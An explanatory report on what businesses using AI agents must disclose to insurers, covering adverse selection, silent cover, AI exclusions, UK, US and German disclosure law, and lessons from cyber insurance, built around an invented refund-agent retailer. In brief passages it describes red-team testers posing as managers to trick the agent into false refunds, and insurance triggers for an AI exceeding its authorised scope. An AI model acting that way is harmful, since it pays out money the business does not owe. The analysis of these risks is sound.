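# What AI deployers should be obliged to disclose to their insurers

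## Why insurers depend on what they are told about AI

A company that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system risks losses if, for example, the system gives a customer wrong information, leaks personal data or pays out money the company doesn't owe. Business insurance moves part of that risk to an insurer, which promises to pay for certain losses in return for a premium. To set the premium, the insurer has to judge how likely the losses are and how large they could be, mostly from what the company tells it. The law already requires businesses to disclose some facts before the contract begins. It is unsettled how much they should have to disclose about an AI system, partly because the company seeking cover often knows little about the system's underlying model.

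The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system in its business. It has usually bought the system from a vendor, which builds and sells products based on an AI model. The developer is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The example used throughout is invented, and its figures are illustrative. A retailer uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little or no human oversight, to process refunds. A vendor built the agent on a developer's language model. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the retailer's policy allows a refund and issues the payment. It handles two million conversations a year. In a similar real case, Air Canada had to honour a discount after its customer service chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026),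 a report on insuring AI agents, recounts the episode. Its lead author works for AIUC, which certifies and insures such agents and so has an interest in the market growing.

### How a business buys cover

The retailer, as applicant, would normally start with a broker, who acts for the buyer, gathers the information and takes it to several insurers. An underwriter at each insurer decides whether to accept the risk, on what terms and at what price. Sometimes the underwriter works for a managing general agent, a firm that underwrites and issues policies on an insurer's behalf while the insurer carries the losses. A reinsurer covers losses too large for the insurer to bear alone.

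Information tends to get lost along this route. The broker summarises what the retailer said, the underwriter keeps what affects the price, and the reinsurer may see little more than totals for a whole book of policies. AI cover lengthens the route. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that managing general agents, backed by capital from Lloyd's of London and other insurers, dominate the market for AI-specific policies. So the firm that questions the retailer about its refund agent may well not be the firm whose money pays the claim.

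### Who knows what

The knowledge that an underwriter would want is spread over three companies, only one of which is applying for insurance.

| Party | Usually knows | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, its results in evaluations (structured tests of behaviour), its known weaknesses, planned changes | What any one retailer does with the model |
| Vendor | The instructions and tools it gave the model, the safeguards around it, faults that other customers reported | Details of the model's training; how the retailer's staff use the product |
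| Deployer | Number of conversations, refund limits, staff checks, complaints, past losses | Most test results for the model, and often the vendor's too |
| Insurer | The application, and claims from its other customers | Nearly all of the above, unless someone supplies it |

Insurers depend less on what they are told about a warehouse, because a surveyor can inspect the building and they have generations of fire claims to compare it with. They have no such record for AI. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Leung and colleagues looked for published loss histories for AI-specific products and found none.

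Insurers would learn less from waiting for claims to build up than they did with older risks. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided has been doubling roughly every four months. Last year's claims therefore come from systems that businesses have since replaced, and a retailer's risk can change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal.

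Some evidence suggests that underwriters overestimate how much they know about their policyholders. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of respondents from the Lloyd's market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, by the consultancy Deloitte, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked different people different questions. Trout and colleagues concede that underwriters may also have picked better-run clients than average, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

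### What missing information does to the price

Suppose an insurer offers cover to 300 retailers, each with a refund agent that handles two million conversations a year. Each costly mistake loses the retailer $100. A hundred of the retailers run their agents carefully, a hundred with moderate care and a hundred carelessly. Each would pay a premium of up to 1.5 times its own expected loss in exchange for certainty. These figures are illustrative.

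| Retailer | Costly mistakes per 10,000 conversations | Expected loss a year | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Middling | 5 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Careless | 12 | $240,000 | $360,000 |

The insurer cannot tell the retailers apart, so it charges them all the average expected loss, $120,000 (leaving out its expenses and profit). The careful retailers decline, because that is four times the most they would pay. The remaining retailers' losses average $170,000, so the insurer loses $50,000 a policy. At renewal it raises the premium to $170,000, and the middling retailers leave too. Only the careless ones are left, at $240,000 each. Two-thirds of the retailers now have no insurance, although each would have bought it at a price that matched its own risk.

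This is adverse selection, in which high-risk applicants buy insurance priced at the average risk and low-risk applicants decline it. Reliable figures for the first column of the table would have prevented this.

A real retailer would probably absorb losses of this size itself and insure against something rarer, such as a faulty update that makes the agent wrongly refuse refunds for a month. Nobody has a mistake rate for that, so the underwriter would have to judge the risk by the retailer's safeguards: whether anyone tests updates before release, how soon staff would notice a jump in refusals, and who can switch the agent off.

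Safeguards seem to differ a good deal between systems that look alike from outside. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results varied dramatically, apparently in large part because of differences in the companies' safeguards.

An insurer does not know how risky an applicant's AI is, and the applicant may not know either. In the textbook account, the applicant does. A retailer that has never seen a test result for its agent cannot judge whether a $120,000 premium is low for the risk. Its ignorance weakens adverse selection but does not make the premium more accurate. Asking the retailer harder questions will not help if only the vendor or the developer has the answers.

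The other standard problem is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Once insured, the retailer might stop having staff check refunds above $200. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites research by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, or by covering losses only if the customer takes certain precautions. Such a condition offers little protection unless the insurer knows which precautions exist when it writes the policy and can check later whether they are still in place.

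### Old policies and silent cover

Most businesses that use AI have no dedicated AI insurance, only ordinary policies, and which of these might pay depends on how the injured party frames the claim. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, calls this "classification risk". If the refund agent exposes customers' card details, the retailer would turn to its cyber policy. If fraudsters talk the agent into paying them, it might try its crime policy. If shareholders say that the board misled them about the technology, it would turn to its directors' and officers' cover. It is less clear which policy would apply if a customer loses money because the agent wrongly refused a refund. The best fit is errors and omissions insurance, which pays for negligent mistakes in a product or service, but technology companies are the main buyers of the technology version and a retailer may not have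 it.

None of these policies needs to mention AI. Cover is silent when a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, but a loss involving it may still fall within the policy's general terms. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent cover held more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. This can only be a rough estimate, because insurers have mostly not asked their customers about AI and so have little data. Silent cover is awkward for disclosure because the insurer carries a risk that it did not ask about or price into the premium.

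The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Old Policies for New Technology* that the customer, too, may assume it has cover and learn only when it makes a claim that the insurer disagrees. Insurance News reported in *Policy wordings written for ‘pre-AI world’* that one in five insurance professionals surveyed by the broker Gallagher had a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of the claims.

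### How exclusions spread

Insurers previously found themselves covering computer attacks under property and liability policies not written for that purpose. They have moved faster with AI. In January 2026, three optional endorsements (additions that change a standard policy) from the Insurance Services Office (ISO) became available for general liability insurance in the United States. ISO, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms that most American insurers build on.

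The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising part. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and completed work. The definition of generative AI is wide and includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusion applies whether the business built the tool or bought it, as the law firm Lathrop GPM explains in *The AI Coverage Gap*, so the retailer could not avoid it by showing that a vendor supplied the tool.

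The ISO endorsements remove little cover from a retailer whose agent gets refunds wrong, because general liability insurance does not normally pay for a customer's purely financial loss. They would remove cover if the agent told a customer that a recalled heater was safe to keep and the heater then started a fire. Some insurers' own exclusions go much further. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone, so it would also exclude the refund dispute.

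The number of businesses that now have such an exclusion is unknown. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April 2026, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). That title overstates the evidence, which is a count of filings with state regulators. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the count, in which Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, found 4,078 records up to the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. A filing allows an insurer to use a form, but does not show how often the insurer attaches it to policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing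 as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In the same article, Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expected rapid adoption but said some insurers might hold back because a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to companies that use it everywhere.

### Cover that names AI

Affirmative AI cover is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. The oldest example is Munich Re's aiSure, which has backed guarantees that an AI system will perform to a stated level since 2018. Most of the rest are recent. Armilla began selling AI liability cover in April 2025, and Testudo followed in January 2026. In September 2026 the insurer CFC extended its AI wording to intellectual property policies, as Recamara (2026) reported in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*. The cyber insurer Coalition announced a set of AI endorsements in early December, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages*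 (2026).

Sellers differ in how much they want to know. Armilla requires continuing assessments of the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, and AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. Testudo advertised a policy without invasive audits for companies like the retailer, and its examples included customer service chatbots. The policy covers a third party's financial loss from AI errors, among other things. At launch, Testudo would not insure vendors that adapt a developer's model for a particular use, so the retailer could have bought the policy but its vendor could not.

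Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, released in November 2026, shows how closely cover can depend on disclosure. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the events that trigger the policy, including an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or failing to operate within established controls. For any of these to apply, someone must have set down the scope, approvals or controls beforehand. If a retailer never set a maximum refund, it will have trouble showing that its AI agent exceeded it.

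Leung and colleagues made the most systematic survey of which AI risks insurers cover, though it runs to May 2026 and so misses that autumn's products. They listed 55 threats, from hallucination (a model's confident invention of false information) to deepfake fraud, and compared them with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six existing types of policy and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position, settled disagreements by discussion, and gave any pair still in dispute the more cautious code. Language models helped to find and check sources.

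| Code | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% |

Among the cases where there was a position, slightly more than half were affirmative. That share doesn't measure how much AI risk is covered, because more than half of the items on the list were AI products, and the count gives a small newcomer the same weight as a whole class of existing policies. The coders also relied on public material, so if a product page named hallucination, they coded hallucination as affirmative, whatever the contract might say. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what insurers say in public, not what they pay, and they call their affirmative count an upper bound.

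The retailer's most obvious worry, an agent that invents a refund rule, is relatively well covered, with eight products publicly offering cover for hallucination. But cover does not seem to follow losses. A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Model drift (the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as conditions change) had seven affirmative codes for cover and no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes.

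## What the law already requires a business to tell its insurer

In most business deals, neither side has to tell the other what it knows before signing. Insurance is an exception, and lawyers in Britain and the United States trace the exception to *Carter v Boehm*, a 1766 London case about a fort in Sumatra.

Roger Carter governed Fort Marlborough, a trading post of the English East India Company, and kept his own trading goods there. In September 1759 he asked his brother in London to insure him against a European enemy's attack on the fort. Charles Boehm underwrote the £10,000 policy the following May. The French had taken the fort a month earlier, but news took at least six months to reach London by sea. According to *Carter v Boehm*, Pearson's history of the dispute, Carter had written to the Company that the fort could not hold out against the French, and he had a letter reporting that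 they had planned an attack in 1758 and dropped the idea. Boehm had heard of neither letter when he underwrote the policy, and he refused to pay.

Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, explained that a person seeking insurance has to disclose the facts that determine the odds because they "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", and the underwriter trusts the insured not to hold them back. If the insured withholds such a fact, even by mistake, the policy is void, because the underwriter has taken on a different risk from the one he agreed to. *The History of Insurance* reprints this part of the judgment, which courts have quoted ever since.

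Carter won, however. According to passages quoted in a summary of *Carter v Boehm*, Mansfield held that the insured may stay silent about what the underwriter knows, ought to know or chooses not to hear about. He criticised Boehm for signing "without asking a question". The war was public knowledge, as Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly* points out, so Carter did not have to tell Boehm that the French might attack.

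Mansfield's reasoning only partly fits the retailer with the refund agent, because its vendor and the developer hold many of the special facts. It is much less clear what the retailer must tell its insurer when it would have to get the facts from someone else.

### The duty of fair presentation

In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to make "a fair presentation of the risk" to its insurer before the contract begins. The duty applies again at each yearly renewal because, according to the official notes to the Act, the law treats a renewal as a new contract. If the two sides change a policy partway through, the business has to present only what is relevant to the change.

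The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. Failing that, it can still comply by telling the insurer enough to alert a prudent insurer to the need to ask more. So the retailer need not describe every failed test of its agent. It might be enough to state that testers got the agent to pay false claims in March and to offer the full report. This second route is older than the Act. *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century* (Davey, 2025) quotes an 1896 judgment to the same effect, which the drafters of the previous statute, the Marine Insurance Act 1906, left out.

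The duty also requires statements of fact to be substantially correct and statements of expectation or belief to be made in good faith. "The agent paid 40 refunds in error last year" is a statement of fact, so the number has to be close enough that a prudent insurer would not care about the difference. "We expect the next version to make fewer mistakes" is an expectation and only has to be honest. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted in *Insurance Contract Law* (2014), the report that led to the Act, that a belief without reasonable grounds can still be in good faith, although the lack of grounds may suggest that it is not. An AI vendor's sales material is full of such beliefs, so the retailer should be careful about repeating them to its insurer as facts.

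### When a fact is material

A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgement about whether to take the risk and on what terms. *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026), a review of recent cases by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that courts ask what a hypothetical prudent underwriter would have thought when the insurer wrote the policy, regardless of what happened later. A fact is material if the underwriter would have wanted to weigh it, even if it would not have changed the decision. Facts that merely raise doubts about the risk can also be material.

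*Berkshire Assets v AXA* (2021) shows how low this threshold is. A property company did not tell AXA that one of its directors faced criminal charges in Malaysia arising from his earlier job at Goldman Sachs. Nobody suggested that he had personally done anything improper, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The court still found the charges material. AXA could avoid the policy (cancel it from the start) because it would not have sold the cover if it had known about the charges.

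The judge also accepted that carelessness and incompetence, as well as dishonesty, may be material. Davey thinks this widens the duty too far, since an insurer interested in these can ask about them. But if other courts follow the judge, a retailer that has run one AI system badly might have to disclose this when insuring another.

The Act's examples of what may be material include anything special or unusual about the risk and any particular concern that led the business to seek cover. A board that buys AI insurance because a test result alarmed it therefore probably has to disclose the result. Another example is whatever people in that class of insurance and field of activity would generally expect a fair presentation to include. Shipowners' insurers have settled expectations, but most AI-specific policies are less than two years old, so this example gives the retailer little guidance.

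### Whose knowledge counts

For this purpose, a company is treated as knowing what its senior management and the people responsible for its insurance know. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how the company manages or organises its activities. The Law Commissions had roughly the board in mind and did not want to include regional or middle managers. According to the official notes, the people responsible for insurance are expected to include the risk manager, any employee who helps to collect data for the insurance, and sometimes the broker.

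The law also treats these people as knowing whatever they suspected and would have found out had they not deliberately avoided asking. Lawyers call this blind-eye knowledge. A risk manager who hears that the refund agent "went strange" over Christmas and decides not to read the incident report may be treated as knowing its contents.

The leading case is *Delos Shipholding v Allianz*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2025. Duncan Cotterill's *UK Court of Appeal rules on fair presentation* calls it the first detailed appellate treatment of knowledge under the duty. Delos owned a single ship, and its only director, a Greek lawyer, faced charges of drug trafficking and membership of a criminal gang, which he denied. He had told nobody at the shipping group about the charges, so nobody told the insurers. After Indonesia detained the ship, the insurers refused to pay.

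The Court of Appeal in *Delos* held that the director was not senior management, despite his title, because he signed what the family behind the company told him to sign and decided nothing himself. By the same reasoning, somebody without a seat on the board can be senior management if they make the important decisions. The retailer's chief technology officer might well qualify, and so might an outside consultant who in practice decides how the company uses AI.

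### The reasonable search, and whether it reaches the developer

A business also "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it should have revealed. It may search by asking people or by any other means. The Law Commissions expected the effort to depend on the size and complexity of the business. A firm with five employees might ask all of them, while a large one might ask every manager above a certain level and check its computer records.

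In *Delos* the insurers argued that someone should have asked the director whether he knew of anything that might affect the risk. The court disagreed. He had no part in running the ship, so the question would have seemed pointless, and there was no evidence that other Greek shipping groups asked it of directors like him. Early users of AI can't easily rely on that kind of comparison, because companies have no established practice yet for searching for AI risks. Courts therefore have little to measure the retailer's search against.

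The information may be "held within the insured's organisation or by any other person". The Act gives agents and people covered by the policy as examples. The Law Commissions thought that a business should sometimes ask outside advisers and suppliers, including technical ones. The vendor of the refund agent is plainly a supplier. The developer is less directly connected to the business, but the wording does not exclude it.

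A reasonable search extends only to information "available" to the business. The Law Commissions treated availability as a question of fact in each case, and noted that a business does not have unlimited access even to its own agents' records, particularly those they hold in confidence for other clients. A developer's public documentation for its model is clearly available to the retailer, while an internal test report that the developer refuses to show anyone probably isn't. It is less clear whether documents are available if the retailer could get them by pressing the developer, or could have secured a right to them in the contract. No reported decision appears to settle whether a reasonable search includes demanding such documents from an AI supplier.

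The duty falls on the business that buys the insurance, so a developer that ignores the retailer's questions does not breach the Act.

### What the business need not mention

Unless the insurer asks, the business can leave out anything that reduces the risk, anything the insurer knows, ought to know or is presumed to know, and anything the insurer has waived its right to be told. These exceptions do not excuse a false statement.

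The law treats an insurer as knowing what the people making the underwriting decision know. It also says the insurer ought to know what its other staff should have passed on to them, and what it holds in records they can easily reach. Davey describes *George on High v Alan Boswell* (2023), in which the High Court treated an underwriter as knowing what its outsourced claims handlers knew, even though it had no system for hearing from them. The case was about correcting the name on a policy, so it is only a guide. But an insurer that has paid several claims over one fault in a popular AI model might find it hard to argue later that a retailer should have told it about that fault.

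An insurer is presumed to know common knowledge and whatever insurers selling the same type of cover in the same field would reasonably know in the ordinary course of business. By now that must include the fact that language models sometimes make things up, but it would not include how often a particular retailer's AI agent does so.

Many insurers now use AI tools that search public sources for information about applicants. Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* suggests that if such tools become standard, courts might treat every insurer as knowing what the tools would have found. The law firm calls the argument credible but notes that courts have not addressed it. If courts accept it, a retailer would have less need to tell its insurer about a model fault that the developer had published.

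Waiver is the exception most likely to surprise insurers. In *Clarendon Dental Spa v Aviva*, the insurer's form asked about past insolvencies of the business and its partners and directors. The dental practice did not disclose the insolvency of former partners and of a company that had once owned its building. The court held that a reasonable reader would take the question to mean current partners and directors, so the insurer had waived disclosure of the other insolvencies by asking it that way. A narrow question can therefore be worse for an insurer than no question. If a form asks the retailer to "list all AI tools approved for use", the retailer could argue that the insurer had shown no interest in unapproved ones.

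### Too much information

Disclosure must be reasonably clear and accessible, which prevents a business from simply handing over everything it has. If the retailer gave its insurer all two million conversation records its agent produces each year, it would technically disclose every mistake the agent made, but the underwriter would learn almost nothing. The official notes call this a "data dump", and add that a very brief or cryptic presentation would not meet the requirement either. An underwriter would learn about as little from the statement "Agent tested to industry standards".

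Browne Jacobson suggests that the standard may loosen as underwriters use AI to read submissions, because a long document is more accessible when software can search it in seconds. That reading of the Act is possible, but a retailer would be unwise to rely on it before a court has ruled. The insurer's software might miss an important record, and the retailer and insurer would then dispute who was at fault.

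### American and German rules

American states differ on how much an applicant must volunteer. Under Section 3105 of New York's Insurance Law, an insurer can void a policy over a false statement only if it would have refused to make that contract had it known the truth. It can show this with evidence of how it treated similar applicants. New York courts generally regard a policy at a higher premium as a different contract, so an insurer can meet the test by showing that it would have charged more. The courts do not usually expect applicants to volunteer what no one asked about, unless the silence amounts to fraud.

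California's rule is closer to Mansfield's. Under sections 330 to 334 of its Insurance Code, each side must in good faith tell the other the facts it knows that are, or that it believes are, material, if the other has no means of finding them out. Even unintentional concealment allows the insurer to rescind (the American term for avoid) the policy. A fact can be material because it would have affected what the insurer asked next. This test suits an unfamiliar technology, since an underwriter who learns that the business's AI agent can issue refunds without approval will want to know the maximum amount.

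Under section 19 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act, an applicant must disclose the facts it knows that matter to the insurer's decision, but only if the insurer has asked about them in text form, which includes email. Separate rules cover deliberate deception, and the parties to large commercial policies can agree on different disclosure rules.

| Law | Must the business volunteer facts? | Must it search for facts it does not know? | Whose judgement decides what is material? |
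|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Yes, within reason | A hypothetical prudent insurer's |
| California | Yes, if the insurer cannot find them out | No general duty | The insurer that should have been told |
| New York | Generally no, apart from fraud | No general duty | The insurer that wrote the policy |
| Germany | Generally no, it must answer questions | No general duty | The insurer's, as shown by its questions |

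### Volunteering or answering

The case for making businesses volunteer information is strongest when the insurer does not know what to ask. An underwriter who has never heard of an AI agent paying the same refund twice will not ask about it. Under the German rule, a retailer that knew of the fault could then usually keep quiet. Volunteering information also saves money, because the insurer does not have to investigate every applicant from scratch.

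But the retailer can volunteer only what it recognises as important. It has to guess what a prudent insurer would think about a technology that few insurers understand. If it guesses wrong, a court will decide after a loss what it should have disclosed, helped by expert underwriters who by then know which fact mattered. The court is supposed to ignore hindsight, but that is hard. A cautious retailer would therefore disclose everything, which brings back the problem of the data dump.

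An insurer's questions tell the applicant what to look for. A retailer that has never considered whether its agent can be switched off quickly will find out if the insurer asks. The insurer is also better placed to choose the questions, since it sees many applicants and their claims, while a retailer knows only its own business. Britain chose to rely on insurers' questions for consumer insurance. The New Law Journal described the proposal that became law in 2012, under which insurers ask about whatever they want to know and consumers take reasonable care to answer fully and accurately. The reasoning was that ordinary people cannot be expected to know what interests an underwriter. Many businesses are no better placed to know which facts about their AI would interest one.

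A duty to answer the insurer's questions is weak where those questions are out of date. A form written for chatbots that only talk would have no question about agents that make payments. Combining this duty with a duty to volunteer information therefore seems better for now. A duty to volunteer works well for bad news that the business already recognises as such, like losses, failed tests and warnings from suppliers, since reporting it takes little effort. It is fairer to make the insurer ask for anything the business would have to look for.

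British law already lets a business and its insurer agree in advance how the business will search for the information it must disclose. The Law Commissions hoped that insurers and large customers would do this with the help of industry protocols. The parties can also agree whose knowledge counts as the business's. The Law Commissions gave the example of a ship's captain, and an AI policy could similarly name the engineer who runs the agent.

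### Four facts about the retailer

Suppose the retailer is applying in the UK for a policy that covers losses from its use of AI. The facts below are invented, and the insurer has not asked about any of them.

Some of the retailer's customer service staff, without approval, paste complaints into a free chatbot to help decide the refunds that the agent refers to them. A prudent insurer would probably want to know, because the chatbot has none of the agent's limits and customers' data may be leaking. The board doesn't know about this, but several team leaders do, so a search for information that left them out might well be unreasonable.

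The question is harder if the staff hide what they are doing. The Law Commissions, relying on a 1960 case about a wharf company, thought that a search could not be expected to produce an employee's admission of negligence. But the retailer could have looked at its network records instead of asking its staff. The Court of Appeal in *Delos* noticed that, because the Act refers to what a search "should reasonably have revealed", a business that asked all the right questions and got false answers might still lose its cover. The court thought this might be unfair, but did not have to decide the point.

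In March, testers claiming to be store managers persuaded the agent to refund orders that did not exist. The retailer had hired them for red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. The vendor fixed the weakness, and the agent passed a second test in April. The failure is very likely still material, since a fact can be material just by raising doubts about the risk. The insurer is presumed to know that people can trick AI agents, but not that testers tricked this one. Because the April result reduces the risk, the retailer need not volunteer it, though it would be foolish not to.

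If the retailer leaves out the March test, it may still keep its cover because of the repair. An insurer has a remedy only if disclosure would have led it to refuse the policy or sell it on different terms. In *The Nancy* (2013), a shipowner had not disclosed that port inspectors had detained its ship over safety defects. The judge found that the insurer would have renewed on the same terms once it learned that the owner had repaired the defects. It is less certain that a repair can make the original failure immaterial. The judge in *Berkshire Assets* was willing to consider the explanation that a business would have given, but Davey describes this approach as far from well established and thinks the evidence would have to be extremely strong.

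An engineer at the retailer has found that the agent sometimes pays a refund twice if the customer's connection drops. The engineer recorded the fault in the software team's list and told no one else. The fault is clearly material if the sums are large enough. An engineer is not senior management, so the company is not automatically treated as knowing about it. But unlike the director in *Delos*, the engineer works on what the policy covers, and it would be odd to insure an AI agent without asking the people who maintain it. A court would probably find that a reasonable search would have included the list of faults.

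The answer may change if the retailer asks the engineer to help fill in the insurance application. Anyone who takes part in obtaining the insurance counts as responsible for it, however junior, and the company is taken to know everything material that person knows. If the engineer leaves the double refunds out of the form, the retailer cannot defend the omission by saying that its search was reasonable. This is awkward, because a business that involves its technical staff will usually give the insurer better information. The business could at least ask those staff to confirm in writing that they have mentioned every serious fault they know of.

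Lastly, the developer has discovered that its model tends to stop following its instructions in very long conversations. If the developer published this, the retailer should probably have read it, though the law may presume that the insurer knows it too. If the developer told only the vendor, the retailer ought to ask the vendor, which may reply that the information is confidential. If the developer told nobody, the retailer has nothing to disclose and has breached no duty. The insurer then covers the fault without knowing about it, unless the policy excludes it.

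A retailer that suspected the fault and avoided asking the developer about it is in a weaker position, but even blind-eye knowledge covers only what the retailer would have learned by asking. If the developer would have refused to answer, the retailer would have learned nothing. Under this duty, the retailer may therefore be safer with a secretive developer than with an open one.

No reported English case appears to have applied these rules to an AI system, and the first decisions that do may never become public. Fearnhead (2025) notes in *The Insurance Act 2015* that courts have heard few cases on the Act since it came into force in 2016, and that standard policies now commonly send disputes to confidential arbitration.

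## How disclosure failed in cyber insurance, and what improved it

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and computer failures, is the closest precedent for AI cover. When insurers began selling it in the 1990s, they had almost no past claims to learn from, and their customers understood the systems at risk far better than they did. Insurers used questionnaires to learn more, but the answers were a poor guide to risk, and relying on them eventually led to expensive ransomware claims.

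### What insurers asked

In the United States, state-licensed insurers generally have to file their application forms and pricing formulas with the state's regulator, so outsiders can read them. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) draws on 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017, which contained 34 different security questionnaires. The median questionnaire had 26 questions and the longest had almost 70.

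The researchers sorted the questions into 118 topics. Of these, 51 concerned policies and procedures and only 21 concerned technology. Insurers were most interested in how much sensitive data a company held, particularly payment card numbers. Few asked about the computers and networks that held the data, and only one asked how much the company spent on security.

When insurers asked about a security policy, they usually asked only whether the company had one, not what was in it. A company could download a template, file it unread and truthfully answer yes. Insurers don't seem to have learned much from experience, since the researchers saw no substantial change in the questionnaires over the period.

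A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how widely a company uses a safeguard. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is a login that needs a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. One company may require it for every system and another only for email, yet both can answer yes. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that questionnaires often miss this kind of detail. Insurers knew of more accurate methods, but many kept using questionnaires because brokers and customers wanted a quick process and could go to a competitor.

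Some insurance buyers had little reason to take the questionnaire seriously. Pain and Romanosky (2026) point out in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that some companies buy cyber cover only because a contract with a customer or supplier requires it. These companies want the certificate and see the questionnaire as an obstacle to getting it.

### How the answers affected the price

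Romanosky and colleagues also found 69 different pricing formulas in the filings.

| How the insurer set the premium | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| One price for every customer | 15 |
| One price, varied only by a basic measure of hazard | 4 |
| Price based on size, industry, past claims and similar factors | 11 |
| The same factors, adjusted for answers about security | 39 |

In 30 of the 69 formulas, then, a company's answers about its security had no effect on its premium.

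The simplest formulas were for small businesses. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a slide presentation of the same research by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, includes one. The insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It then set the price at $153 so that 35% of the premium would remain after expected losses. A business paid $153 whether it backed up its files every night or never.

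For larger companies, insurers set a base premium from revenue or assets. In one example in the slides, the base premium was $5,000 for a company with assets of up to $100 million and $11,000 for one with assets between $500 million and $1 billion. The insurer then multiplied the premium by an industry factor, from 0.85 for builders and accountants to 1.20 for hospitals and universities.

Some insurers added security factors to their premium calculations. One in California asked whether the applicant had an information security policy, and whether it kept the policy current and reviewed it at least once a year. The underwriter then multiplied part of the premium by a number of their choice, between 0.80 and 0.90 if both answers were yes and between 1.10 and 1.20 if both were no. A company that answered yes to both could therefore pay up to a third less for that part than one that answered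 no to both, although neither question covered what the policy required anyone to do.

Insurers also had to justify their prices to regulators, and 56 of the filings included an explanation. Many insurers admitted they had no reliable data. Some borrowed figures from other types of insurance. One based its forecast of cyber losses on ten years of claims against people who manage pension funds and the like. Another explained that "we have not experienced any claims over the past three years". Some insurers copied competitors' prices, which professionals told the researchers is common and accepted in insurance. However, this works badly if the competitors are guessing too.

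A filed formula shows how an insurer may calculate a price, but underwriters do not always follow it. Pain and Romanosky's report includes better evidence of how underwriters behave, from Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen. Ning took records from one of the largest American insurance brokers on policies sold between 2019 and 2022. He combined them with data on cyber incidents and with security scores, which specialist companies calculate by scanning a firm's systems from the outside. The broker had also surveyed companies about their security, which let Ning compare those that intended to apply for cover with those that got it.

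Companies were more likely to apply for cover after an incident or a fall in their outside security score. Among applicants, that score did not significantly predict who got cover, but companies' own descriptions of their security did. The score also had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers seem to have protected themselves mainly by limiting how much cover they sold, particularly to large companies.

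Ning's results are consistent with adverse selection, since riskier companies sought cover and insurers did not fully charge them for the risk. Ning found no sign of moral hazard, as companies' security did not get worse after they bought insurance. The data came from one broker, and the survey results covered only two years. Ning also notes that many smaller insurers had no access to the security scores, and that the companies producing the scores sometimes revised them after an incident, which makes the scores look more predictive than they were at the time. Even so, insurers that could have checked their customers' answers seem to have relied heavily on them.

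Even an accurate discount might have changed little. In an example from Pain and Romanosky, a company could save $10,000 on a policy by making a security improvement that costs $100,000, and it would probably choose not to make the improvement.

### The ransomware losses

Claims for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers had not seen this coming and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up with the claims.

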